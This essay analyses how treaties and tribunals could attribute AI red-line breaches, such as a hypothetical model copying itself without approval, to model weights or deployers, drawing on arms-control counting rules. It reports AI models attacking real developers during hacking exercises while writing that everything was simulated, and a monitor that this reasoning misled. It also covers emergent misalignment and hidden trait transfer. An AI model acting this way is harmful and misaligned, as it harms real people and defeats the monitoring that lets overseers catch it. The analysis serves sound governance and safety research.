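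The summer's incidents mostly resemble the row for the combination. Opus 4.7 attacked the company when nobody had mentioned authorization but not when a note forbade it, while Mythos 5.1, given the same transcript without the note, usually held back. Mythos 5 is closer to the row for the model because it kept attacking across so many different edits, but even its behavior depended on where a warning appeared in the transcript.

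### "But for the tools"

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is almost certainly true, and Marram could say much the same about Quayside's command line. But the model may still be to blame, even if nothing would have happened without the tools.

The deployer can make the same argument in reverse. Opus 5, given the same tools and history at the point where Mythos 5 decided to publish its package, never published it. Without Mythos 5's weights, the package would probably not have gone out. A gas explosion likewise needs both a leak and a flame. The plumber who left the leak and the person who lit a cigarette next to the warning sign can each correctly say that nothing would have exploded without the other's mistake. If that were a defence for both of them, nobody would have caused the explosion. Courts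 use the "but for" question to find out whether something was a cause, and an event can have several causes.

The "but for" question fails in a different way when either cause would have been enough alone, as in the last row of the table. Quayside could correctly say that the shipping company's order would have produced the copying anyway, and the shipping company could say the same about Quayside's adaptation. A tribunal that asked only the "but for" question would then have to find neither responsible.

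Both causes turned out to be necessary, so the remaining question is who should have known better. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable, and that it had no system for monitoring the exercise live. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior this severe, and that it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring. Anthropic is expanding the training it had left out and has added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

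The division between model and system is less clear for safeguards, because the model can cause a safeguard in the system to fail. Anthropic tested what its safeguards would have done in the three incidents it studied closely. The anti-hacking filters it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor, which is also a language model, had treated as true a statement in Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. A deployer relying on that monitor would have lost its protection because of text that the weights produced, so inadequate monitoring would have been only part of the cause.

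### Can a simulation convict a model?

Nearly all of these experiments are simulations, which is a problem when the models justified their harmful actions by writing that they were in one. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it had correctly written that the environment, or at least the people in it, was not real. A developer could fairly object that the model harmed nobody and had recognized that it would not.

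However, Mythos 5 wrote the same thing on the real internet, which weakens this objection. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning from the AISI incident, where it noted that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real" but still treated the developers there as part of the exercise. The same weights could recognize signs of a real system more often. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the package incident one at a time, they judged 79 percent of the results to be such signs. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly done so for about 1 percent.

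Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation. That seems especially right for red lines, because a model that cannot reliably tell a simulation from the real world will eventually act in the real world as it does in simulations.

The percentages are still unreliable, though, because awareness of a test can push them in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more freely, while one that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave unusually well. Järviniemi and colleagues think the latter may partly explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked in their replays, and they left GPT-6 Astra out of that part of the study because it recognized simulations too often. Anthropic adds that its automated tester tries to provoke misbehavior, so its rates are probably too high.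 Mythos 5 scored 82 percent in Anthropic's simulation and went out of bounds in about 21 percent of its runs in AISI's exercise on the live internet. The exercises differed in many ways, but the 82 percent does not represent the odds of an attack in ordinary use.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, but they become less reliable if one model suspects a simulation more readily than another. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 suspected one less often than Mythos 5, which accounts for some of their lower scores. They were also less likely to do severe harm when they had concluded that the scene was fake, and this second difference does seem to come from the weights.

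A tribunal would still have to obtain the materials. Rerunning a closed model requires the developer's cooperation, and whoever ran the system has the transcript. AISI and Anthropic negotiated terms that let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts of the British incident, and both agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, access for its own reviews.

Quayside might be less forthcoming. Marram's weights are public, so a tribunal that knew the shipping company's order could fill in both columns for the original model without asking anyone. If the original hardly ever copied itself, that would rule out the order as a sufficient cause. But the rows for a faulty adaptation and a faulty combination are identical in those two columns, so the tribunal would need Quayside's adapter to tell them apart.

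## When a modified model still counts as the same model

The weights seem the easiest thing to name in a finding of breach. Quayside can rewrite its scaffold every week, and its forty copies stop running when somebody turns off the servers, but all forty use the same file downloaded from Marram, and that file doesn't change. A treaty body could also identify the file exactly by its hash, a short string of characters computed from a file of any size. Two different files practically never produce the same hash, so a treaty could list each forbidden model on a single line.

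Changing even one of the billions of numbers in a model's weight file completely changes the file's hash, though nobody using the model would notice a difference. A short fine-tune can also turn a polite assistant into one that recommends violence while barely changing the weights. A tribunal that wants to rule on "Marram's model" therefore needs a test of whether the model in front of it is still that model, and the available tests measure quite different things.

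### Comparing the files

A matching hash is excellent evidence of an exact copy, but a mismatch is little reason to treat the model as a different one. Many users quantize a model, which means rounding its numbers so that it fits on a smaller computer. This alters almost every number but usually changes the model's behavior only slightly. The hash of Marram's file also would not cover Quayside's separate adapter, so an inspector would have to hash both files.

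Comparing the weights number by number tolerates more modification. Ordinary fine-tuning changes each number only a little, whereas models trained separately from random starting points have no such resemblance, so the comparison can recognize a fine-tuned or compressed descendant. Someone can defeat it without much difficulty by reordering the nodes within a layer, along with their connections, which rearranges the numbers without changing any output. The investigator also needs both weight files, and a company that sells access over the internet does not share its file.

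Comparing weights doesn't reveal distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs. Many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same outputs, so this training doesn't push the student's weights toward the teacher's. If the student has fewer layers, its weights don't correspond one-to-one with the teacher's. A forbidden ability could therefore pass from teacher to student while their weights looked unrelated. If both models started from the same base model, their weights will look alike, but they would look alike without distillation too.

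### Asking the model questions

Testing a model's provenance requires only sending it prompts and reading its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspected parent and child the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token, a word or piece of a word. Because unrelated models sometimes agree, they also compare the child with several unrelated control models. They infer descent only if the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control.

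On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 percent of the pairs the test flagged were true parent-child pairs, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of all such pairs. Heavy modification can hide a model's parentage, and shared training data can make unrelated models look related.

The test's results also depend on how the tester formats the questions. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, ran it on 770 pairs of models, often sending plain text to one model and chat-formatted text to the other. Its score fell to 0.556, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.988 when both models received plain text.

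Their own method compares wrong answers, because shared wrong answers are stronger evidence that two models are related than shared right ones. It picks 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong, where the wrong answer stays the same when the options are reordered, leads the other options by a clear margin, and is one that an unrelated model rarely gives. The suspected derivative then answers the same questions. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1 percent of unrelated pairs, the method detected 87.8 percent of related pairs. That threshold rests on few cases, since 1 percent of the 672 unrelated pairs is about seven.

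Even if the 1 percent false positive rate is accurate, it can produce many false accusations. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 services, 20 of which run descendants of a banned model. At these rates, it would correctly flag about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of its accusations would be false. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement. Both tests also assume that nobody is trying to evade them. The largest model in either study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

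A more basic limit is that these tests detect only whether models share an origin. Marram's original, Quayside's version and a hospital's version would all correctly match one another, whether or not any of them copies itself.

### How much change is too much?

A regulator could instead consider how much went into the modification. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists possible measures, including the money spent, the computing power used, and the amount and variety of data. The EU's AI Office sets the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute. Such a rule is easy to apply, because a modifier usually knows how much compute it used. But the rule can miss drastic changes in a model's conduct. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples has caused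 such changes, and if each example is 500 tokens long, it adds only about 0.00003 percent to the training of a model that learned from 10 trillion tokens.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would rather measure behavior directly, and they offer two ways to do it. One tests both versions in four broad areas, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, and adds up the differences in ability. If the original scores 5, 4, 6 and 3 and the modified version scores 5, 4, 7 and 3, the distance between them is 1. The other compares answers to individual questions, correcting for agreement by chance:

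κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two versions have an agreement of 0.9 and chance alone would give 0.6, κ is 0.75. A κ of 1 means complete agreement.

They prefer the ability scores, because EU law defines general-purpose models by their breadth. For a red line, this is probably the wrong choice. Quayside's adapter could leave all four scores unchanged while raising self-copying attempts from 1 to 42 per 100 runs, and the distance would be zero. They recognize that a model's propensities can change while its abilities stay the same, but leave measuring this to future work. They also set no threshold for either measure, because they regard that as a policy choice.

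Any threshold creates a further problem when people modify a model repeatedly. Suppose a distance of more than 2 makes a new model, and three firms in turn each move it by 1 in the same direction. Each firm's version counts as the same model as the one before it, yet the third firm's version is 3 away from the original and counts as new. This conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "same", under which if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. A tribunal can avoid the problem by always measuring from the model named in the charge rather than from the previous version.

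The table shows how the tests would probably classify four altered versions of Marram's model.

| Change | Hash | Weight comparison | Provenance test | Added training | Broad ability scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number edited | Different | Same | Related | Same | Same |
| Every number rounded | Different | Close | Related | Same | Slightly lower |
| Small fine-tune that causes self-copying | Different | Close | Related | Same | Same |
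| Distillation into a smaller, separately built model | Different | No match | Uncertain | Different | Depends on the student |

A small fine-tune is the change that matters most to a red line, and only the hash distinguishes the fine-tuned model from the original. The hash also changes after a harmless edit to one number.

### Substantial and insubstantial changes

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that modifies a model should take on the provider's legal duties if the modification is substantial. They count a modification as substantial if it exceeds the one-third compute threshold or if a structured assessment of its likely consequences reveals a major new risk. Extensive retraining is substantial, while system prompts, retrieval databases and light fine-tuning normally are not. However, a retrieval database might be substantial if it held documents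 from a nuclear oversight agency rather than ordinary company files.

Sun and colleagues object that this "merely shifts the ambiguity" to the word "substantial". They also object that both this proposal and the behavioral one judge whether somebody has modified a model without first defining the model. The nuclear archive is an example, since it can make a modification substantial without changing any weights. But Sun and colleagues' own definition settles only which parts to compare and leaves open how large a change makes a new model.

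The word "substantial" is less vague when applied to a specific prohibition. A tribunal hearing a charge of self-copying can ask whether the modification materially changed how often the model copies itself, and ignore whether Quayside's version writes better poetry. On that approach, the same two files could count as one model under a rule on self-copying and as two under a rule on weapons advice. This would complicate a single public register of models, but it suits the purpose of a charge better than a general measure of resemblance. EU law already takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that an unplanned change makes a "new" system if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

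### Small fine-tunes with broad effects

The best evidence that a small modification can greatly change a model's behavior comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no comment or warning. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including some answers that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50 percent.

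In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. They suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers.

Later work suggests the effect is less regular. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that Betley's team chose its eight main questions after seeing interesting answers, and that the rate of misaligned answers on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6 percent. Stopping early avoided misalignment in most of the affected training runs. One model had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared.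 Betley's team had doubted that early stopping would work because the model they tracked was still improving at coding after misalignment set in.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, gave eight open models the same thirteen narrow fine-tunes and measured eight kinds of bad behavior before and after. They scored each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

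Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The average ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and Qwen's may be low because the adapters were applied to only some of its components. Still, the same training affected the models very differently. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors. A low score for general misalignment is therefore poor evidence that a model will avoid a particular forbidden act.

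These differences make it harder for Marram to blame everything on Quayside. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, so the original weights contribute to the result. But starting out well aligned doesn't necessarily make a model robust to fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different early training all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including one that had started with a much lower rate of misalignment.

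*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which three common fixes reduced misalignment but also hid some of it, so that it appeared only in response to particular prompts, including some entirely harmless ones. Quayside could therefore retrain its model, pass the old test and still have a misaligned model.

### Traits that pass through plain numbers

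A model can also acquire a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that broke the numerical format. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student named the owl more than 60 percent of the time when asked for its favorite animal, up from 12 percent.

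Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. This time the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model trained to write insecure code, and the researchers deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666. About 10 percent of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate among control students. When the teacher instead supplied correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered for any sign of misalignment, the rate was about 8 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for controls.

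Traits passed from teacher to student only when the two had the same base model or closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point. The effect was less consistent in open models, where preferences for some animals never transferred.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain why the shared start matters. A simple case shows the idea. Teacher and student begin with identical weights, and a little training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then shift by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small step toward those outputs, measured by squared error, its weights move in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's is

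*d* · *JᵀJd* = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so whatever the outputs are about, the student never moves against the teacher and nearly always moves at least partly the same way. If the two models start from different weights, the same change in the weights has a different effect in each, and the argument fails. The theorem covers only one small training step, so the experiments are better evidence for a full course of training.

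Suppose a fourth firm fine-tunes Marram's original model on repair logs written by Quayside's misbehaving version. Weight comparisons and provenance tests would correctly place the result in Marram's family, but they would not reveal Quayside's part in it, which only training records would reliably show. Cloud and colleagues therefore suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave.

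### Proving the charge, and answering it

Someone who attributes self-copying to Marram's weights has to prove that those weights were running and that they, not something added later, caused the behavior. A hash logged on the night of the incident would settle whether they were running. To prove causation, the complainant has to show that the original model, without Quayside's adapter, attempts self-copying much more often than comparable models do across a fair range of settings. If the complaint also covers derived models, the complainant should test a sample of them, because fine-tuning can remove a behavior as well as add one.

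Marram's best answer is to keep the original model and rerun it. Hacker and Holweg recommend this, and they think it reasonable to place the fault with the customization if the base model behaves properly under standard test conditions. But standard conditions are too easy a test here, so the rerun should use the tools and the order from that night.

If the original tries to copy itself in 1 run out of 100 and the adapted version tries in 42, the adaptation is plainly involved, but there are two possible explanations. Something in Quayside's repair records may have taught the model to copy itself, or Marram's safety training may have been so fragile that any fine-tuning would have broken it. Domingues and colleagues have a method that can tell these apart. For nearly every harmful fine-tune, they trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls barely changed.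 Marram could do the same with Quayside's repair requests. If the control tries to copy itself in 2 runs out of 100, the fault lies in Quayside's answers. If it tries in 40, Marram has proved that the modification triggered the conduct, but also that its own weights were dangerously easy to spoil.

One control is not enough, because training involves chance. Three of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein studied became misaligned in only one of two otherwise identical training runs. Anyone can test Quayside's adapter directly because it is a finished file, but testing a claim about what its records would normally do to a model requires repeated training runs.

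*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample of the record that someone who modifies a model could keep. It traces a fall in a model's rate of recommending urgent medical care, from 29.0 to 10.8 percent, to a fine-tune. Intervening on one layer raised the rate to 22.6 percent, which is evidence that the fine-tune worked partly through that layer. Lawyers would still have to decide whether the model now needs a new assessment.

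If the charge succeeds, a published hash would let hosting sites remove exact copies of the weights, but anyone could evade the list by changing one number in them. To cover modified copies, a treaty could presume that every model built from those weights shares the fault until its owner shows otherwise. Arms control treaties have made similar presumptions about missile types, and export controls cover the derivatives of some goods. Subliminal learning is a reason to extend the presumption to models trained on the banned model's outputs, at least when they share its base model. Rebutting the presumption would be harder for some owners than for others. Quayside has the adapter, the records and the servers to run a few hundred trials, while a hobbyist who downloaded a merged model with no documentation may not know that it contains Marram's weights.

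## Arms control rules that judge a whole type by one test

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a presumption about nuclear missiles much like the presumption that every relative of a faulty model shares the fault. Neither country would let the other look inside the nose of every missile, and satellites cannot count warheads through a silo lid. Their negotiators therefore wrote two kinds of rule that made most inspections unnecessary. A type rule treats every item of a type as having a property that one item has shown in a test. A counting rule assigns each item a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carries.

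### SALT II

The two governments signed SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, in June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. At most 1,200 of the launchers could be for missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that separate in flight and head for different targets. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, neither side could send inspectors into the other's territory. Each relied on its own satellites, radars and listening stations.

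Once a missile type had flown with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if the type had also flown with only one. All four Soviet types on the original list had flown both ways, so fitting one of these missiles with a single warhead did not exempt it from the limit.

The same rule applied to launchers. If one launcher had contained or fired a missile with MIRVs, all launchers of that type counted as MIRV launchers, except those used for tests and training. The parties also agreed to count every intercontinental missile launcher around two Soviet towns, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a MIRV launcher. The treaty gives no reason, but the usual explanation is that some silos there held single-warhead missiles and looked too much like the silos that held MIRVs.

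An owner could exempt some items from a type rule by making them visibly different. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, and the treaty gave it six months to alter them so that the other side could see they were unable to do a heavy bomber's job. The differences had to affect what the aircraft could do, so repainting them would not have been enough.

Neither side ratified SALT II, though both honored it until 1986. President Reagan abandoned it that year, complaining among other things that the Soviet Union had deployed a second new type of missile, the SS-25, when each side was allowed only one. The Soviet government said the SS-25 was a modernized version of an older missile, the SS-13. The two sides disagreed about how much change makes a new type, as Marram and Quayside might disagree about how much fine-tuning makes a new model.

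### START I and its paper warheads

START I, which the same two governments signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads. The official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, explains that these "warheads" were units of account. The treaty used "reentry vehicle" for the physical object on the missile. Each existing missile type had an agreed number of warheads. For a new type, the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* text sets the number at the most reentry vehicles that any missile of the type has carried in a flight test.

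That rule gave each side a reason to test its missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, and the negotiators added two safeguards. If a missile went through the maneuver for releasing a warhead during a test, the maneuver counted as a warhead even if nothing came off. There was also a minimum, known informally as the 40 percent rule:

minimum warheads = 0.4 × throw-weight / weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down

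Throw-weight is roughly the weight a missile can deliver, including its warheads and the equipment that releases them. If a new missile had a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 100 kilograms each, 40 percent of its throw-weight (440 kilograms) divided by the weight of one reentry vehicle would be 4.4. The missile would therefore count as carrying at least four warheads, even if it had only ever flown with one.

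For bombers, the paper total was deliberately too low. The table shows the rule for bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers under the discount | 150 | 180 |
| Warheads attributed to each | 10 | 8 |
| Attributed total | 1,500 | 1,440 |
| Cruise missiles each could carry | 20 | 16 |
| Possible real total | 3,000 | 2,880 |

If all its other weapons were counted exactly, the United States could have reached the limit of 6,000 with 7,500 real weapons. The usual justification for the discount is that bombers take hours to arrive, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack. The discount was also tolerable because the two sides' gaps, 1,500 and 1,440 weapons, were nearly equal. From the 151st American bomber on, the discount ended and a type rule applied again. Some B-52H bombers could carry 12 cruise missiles and others 20,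 but every B-52H over the threshold counted as 20.

For missiles, the total on paper could be too high. In 1987 the two sides had attributed seven warheads to the Soviet SS-N-18, a submarine missile. In late 1990 Soviet officials said that every SS-N-18 now carried three, and that they had destroyed all the platforms built to hold seven. Their foreign minister wrote that the new front end could not hold more than three. The Americans accepted the lower number, so a hundred of these missiles counted as 300 warheads instead of 700. For most later reductions of more than two warheads per missile, START I likewise required the owner to destroy and replace the platform, although nobody had a right to check this.

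### When is a missile new?

Both treaties defined a new type numerically, and any one of the differences in the table was enough to make a missile new. The START I thresholds come from a companion commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*.

| Feature | SALT II | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any difference | Any difference |
| Liquid or solid fuel in any stage | Any difference | Any difference |
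| Launch weight | More than 5% | At least 10% |
| Length | More than 5% | At least 10%, for the first stage or the whole missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5% | At least 5%, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of at least 21%, with a change of at least 5% in first-stage length |

The thresholds differ partly because the treaties created opposite incentives. SALT II banned nearly all new types of land-based missile, so a state that improved a missile wanted it to count as the old type, and a low threshold made that harder. START I gave each new type its own warhead count, so a state might want to pass off an old missile as new. According to the American commentary, the higher thresholds were meant to make a state do substantial engineering and flight testing before it could claim a new type.

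An AI company would want its updated model to count as new when someone alleges that the old one violated a rule, but as the same model when a new one would need a safety assessment. A single threshold for sameness cannot prevent both evasions, which is another reason to define sameness separately for each rule.

START I dealt with gradual change by measuring missiles against the types already declared. A country that lengthened a missile by 4 percent three times would end up with one about 12.5 percent longer than the original, past the 10 percent threshold. A tribunal could similarly measure a changed AI model against the one named in the charge.

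### New START counted real warheads

New START, which took effect in 2011, dropped the fixed warhead counts for missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the treaty's limit of 1,550 covered the warheads actually on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber. A missile built for ten warheads but carrying three counted as three. Each side declared how many warheads its missiles carried, and inspectors could visit a base at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads.

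This was more accurate than START I for missiles, but it depended on access for inspectors. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. A type rule depends less on inspectors, because most of the evidence for it comes from tests that the other side can watch from a distance.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, wrote that this left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades, and mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has less reason to accept limits,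 since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

On November 19 the three presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits on arsenals in their statement. So as of December 2026 none of these counting rules is in force, though they remain useful as models.

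### Adding two tests together: the 9M729

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It too had a type rule. If one ground-launched missile had a forbidden range, all missiles of its type were banned. As an exception, a cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft could be tested from a fixed launcher on land if the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from an operational one.

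The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, and later identified the missile as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. The long flight could have been legal by itself if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and the short flight could have been legal by itself because of its range. Coats argued that the two tests together produced a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

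Russia denied this. At a briefing in January 2019, its officers displayed the missile's launch canister and said that the 9M729 could fly no farther than 480 kilometers. They said the missile was longer than an earlier one because it had a bigger warhead. The US accusation depended on the same type of missile having made both flights, but outsiders could not check this because the United States did not publish its test data. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

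If the same missile did fly both times, the inference is sound, because a missile's range depends on its engine and fuel and hardly at all on whether the launcher has wheels. The same kind of inference would be much weaker for an AI model, whose conduct can depend on a combination of circumstances. Suppose that in one test Quayside's model copies itself to another server when ordered to, and in another it restarts a printer without asking permission. Neither act breaks a rule against unapproved self-copying, and the two results together don't show that the model would copy itself without permission. It might still ask before copying itself, even though it didn't ask before restarting a printer. But a tribunal could test directly whether the model copies itself without permission, which takes little effort with software.

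### A type rule for AI models

If one instance of a model has copied itself without approval, a type rule for AI might treat every deployed system that uses that model, or a model derived from it, as able to do the same. A system would be exempt only if its owner showed a difference that an inspector could verify. This wording is adapted from the missile treaties and does not come from any AI proposal.

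In Quayside's case, one night's log would be enough to bring all forty copies under the rule. The complainant would not need evidence of what the other thirty-nine did. Quayside would have to show that some of its copies were different, which seems fair because it holds the evidence.

START I reversed the burden of proof in much the same way for large bombers. Any bomber with an area of more than 310 square meters, seen from directly above, counted as a heavy bomber unless its owner convinced the other side that it had neither long-range nuclear cruise missiles nor a range of more than 8,000 kilometers. A satellite photograph shows a plane's area but not its range, so the treaty used area to decide which side had to prove the range. Descent from a model known to misbehave could serve the same purpose for AI, since a regulator can test for descent, though imperfectly, by sending a model prompts.

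The two safeguards against timid testing would also transfer well. A model that went through every step of copying itself in a simulated network would count as having done it, just as a missile's release maneuver counted even if the missile released nothing. An equivalent of the 40 percent rule would presume a minimum level of ability from a model's general skills. Without such a rule, a developer could keep its model from being counted as able to copy itself by never testing it for that. START I allowed something similar for the American B-2, which did not count as a cruise-missile bomber as long as nobody had test-fired such a missile from one. That was reasonable for bombers, because an air force is unlikely to rely on a weapon it has never fired, but companies sell models without testing them for every dangerous behavior.

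### Who gets to run the test?

A missile type had one owner. The Soviet government decided whether to test the RS-18 with several warheads, and it knew the consequences under the treaty. Marram has no such control over its model. Quayside can fine-tune the downloaded file until the model copies itself, and so can a competitor that wants to ruin Marram. If the result counted against the whole model family, anyone could put every user of the model in violation by altering one copy.

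The presumption should therefore cover only the model that misbehaved and the models made from it. Here, that means Quayside's version and anything other firms built on it. The presumption would extend to Marram's original only if someone reproduced the behavior there, using the same tools and instructions. Until then, the hospital that fine-tuned Marram's model on X-rays would have nothing to prove.

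A further difference is that missile programs were hard to hide. Milburn and Watman's *SALT II* (1979), a paper on verification, points out that a secret missile has to get through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if American sensors had only a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. This assumes the four chances are independent, which is optimistic, since a country that hides one stage well may hide the others well too. But the paper also estimates that a major weapon took at least ten years from research to deployment, which left plenty of time to detect it.

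Quayside could fine-tune a model in an afternoon on rented servers. If each change gives outsiders only one chance to notice it, and the odds are again 50 percent, half of such changes will go undetected. The missile treaties also protected access to the evidence. START I generally prohibited each side from encrypting or jamming the data that its missiles radioed back during test flights. An AI company's test results stay on its own computers unless a law or contract requires it to share them.

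### Differences that stay different

The Soviet Union got a lower count for the SS-N-18 after saying it had destroyed the old platforms, which would have taken factories and time to rebuild. Quayside could delete the passwords from thirty-nine copies before an inspection and restore them that evening. An instruction telling the model not to copy itself would be even easier to remove. Further training might change the model's conduct, but an inspector cannot see that change from outside, and some fixes hide bad behavior without removing it.

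A regulator should probably accept a difference between copies only if Quayside could not undo it alone. For example, the company that owns the rented servers could block connections to all but a list of approved addresses and keep its own log of changes to the list. A copy behind that block could not reach a stranger's machine, whatever its weights were like. START I let owners choose the features that distinguished their exempt items, but it required them to exhibit those features and required some of the differences to be functional. Quayside could have the same freedom to choose, but giving a copy a new name would not be enough to clear it.

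New START suggests another option for companies willing to admit inspectors. Quayside could declare the tools and permissions of each copy, and inspectors could check a random sample. If four of the forty copies secretly had open network access, checking one would have a 10 percent chance of finding the deception, and checking five would have a 43 percent chance. The inspectors would have to freeze the servers before announcing which copies they had chosen, because software, unlike a missile, can be changed within minutes.

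### Counted or condemned

SALT II and START I set limits well above zero, so the negotiators could tolerate errors about individual missiles, and for bombers they deliberately chose inaccurate counting rules. Counting a single-warhead missile as if it had several used up one of the 1,200 places allowed for multiple-warhead missiles, but it did not by itself put the owner in violation. A red line sets the limit at zero, so any system that a type rule wrongly includes is wrongly counted as a breach.

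The INF Treaty also had a limit of zero, and a finding against Russia's 9M729 made every deployed missile of that type illegal. Admitting the charge would therefore have had severe consequences for Russia, and the dispute lasted until the treaty ended. A company whose whole product line would become illegal after one bad run would have a similar reason to deny everything or to stop looking for problems. Whether one bad run should count as a breach is a separate question.

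For AI, the type rule would be safer if it imposed duties without establishing guilt. After the incident, Quayside would have to disconnect the command line from all forty copies within a day, and could reconnect each one after proving that it was safe. Firms that had built on Quayside's version would have to do the same. A formal finding of breach would still require evidence about the particular system involved. The thirty-nine customers whose copies had behaved well would lose their repair service for a few days. That is a real drawback, but a much smaller one than leaving thirty-nine copies that might repeat the incident connected to the internet during a legal dispute.

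## Export control rules that follow an item into its derivatives

Export rules more often depend on where an item came from, whereas a missile treaty groups weapons that are built alike. A government that restricts the sale of an aircraft part wants to stop foreign companies from getting around the restriction by fitting the part into a larger machine or using the blueprint to make their own. The United States has especially detailed rules to prevent this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses, while the State Department controls weapons.

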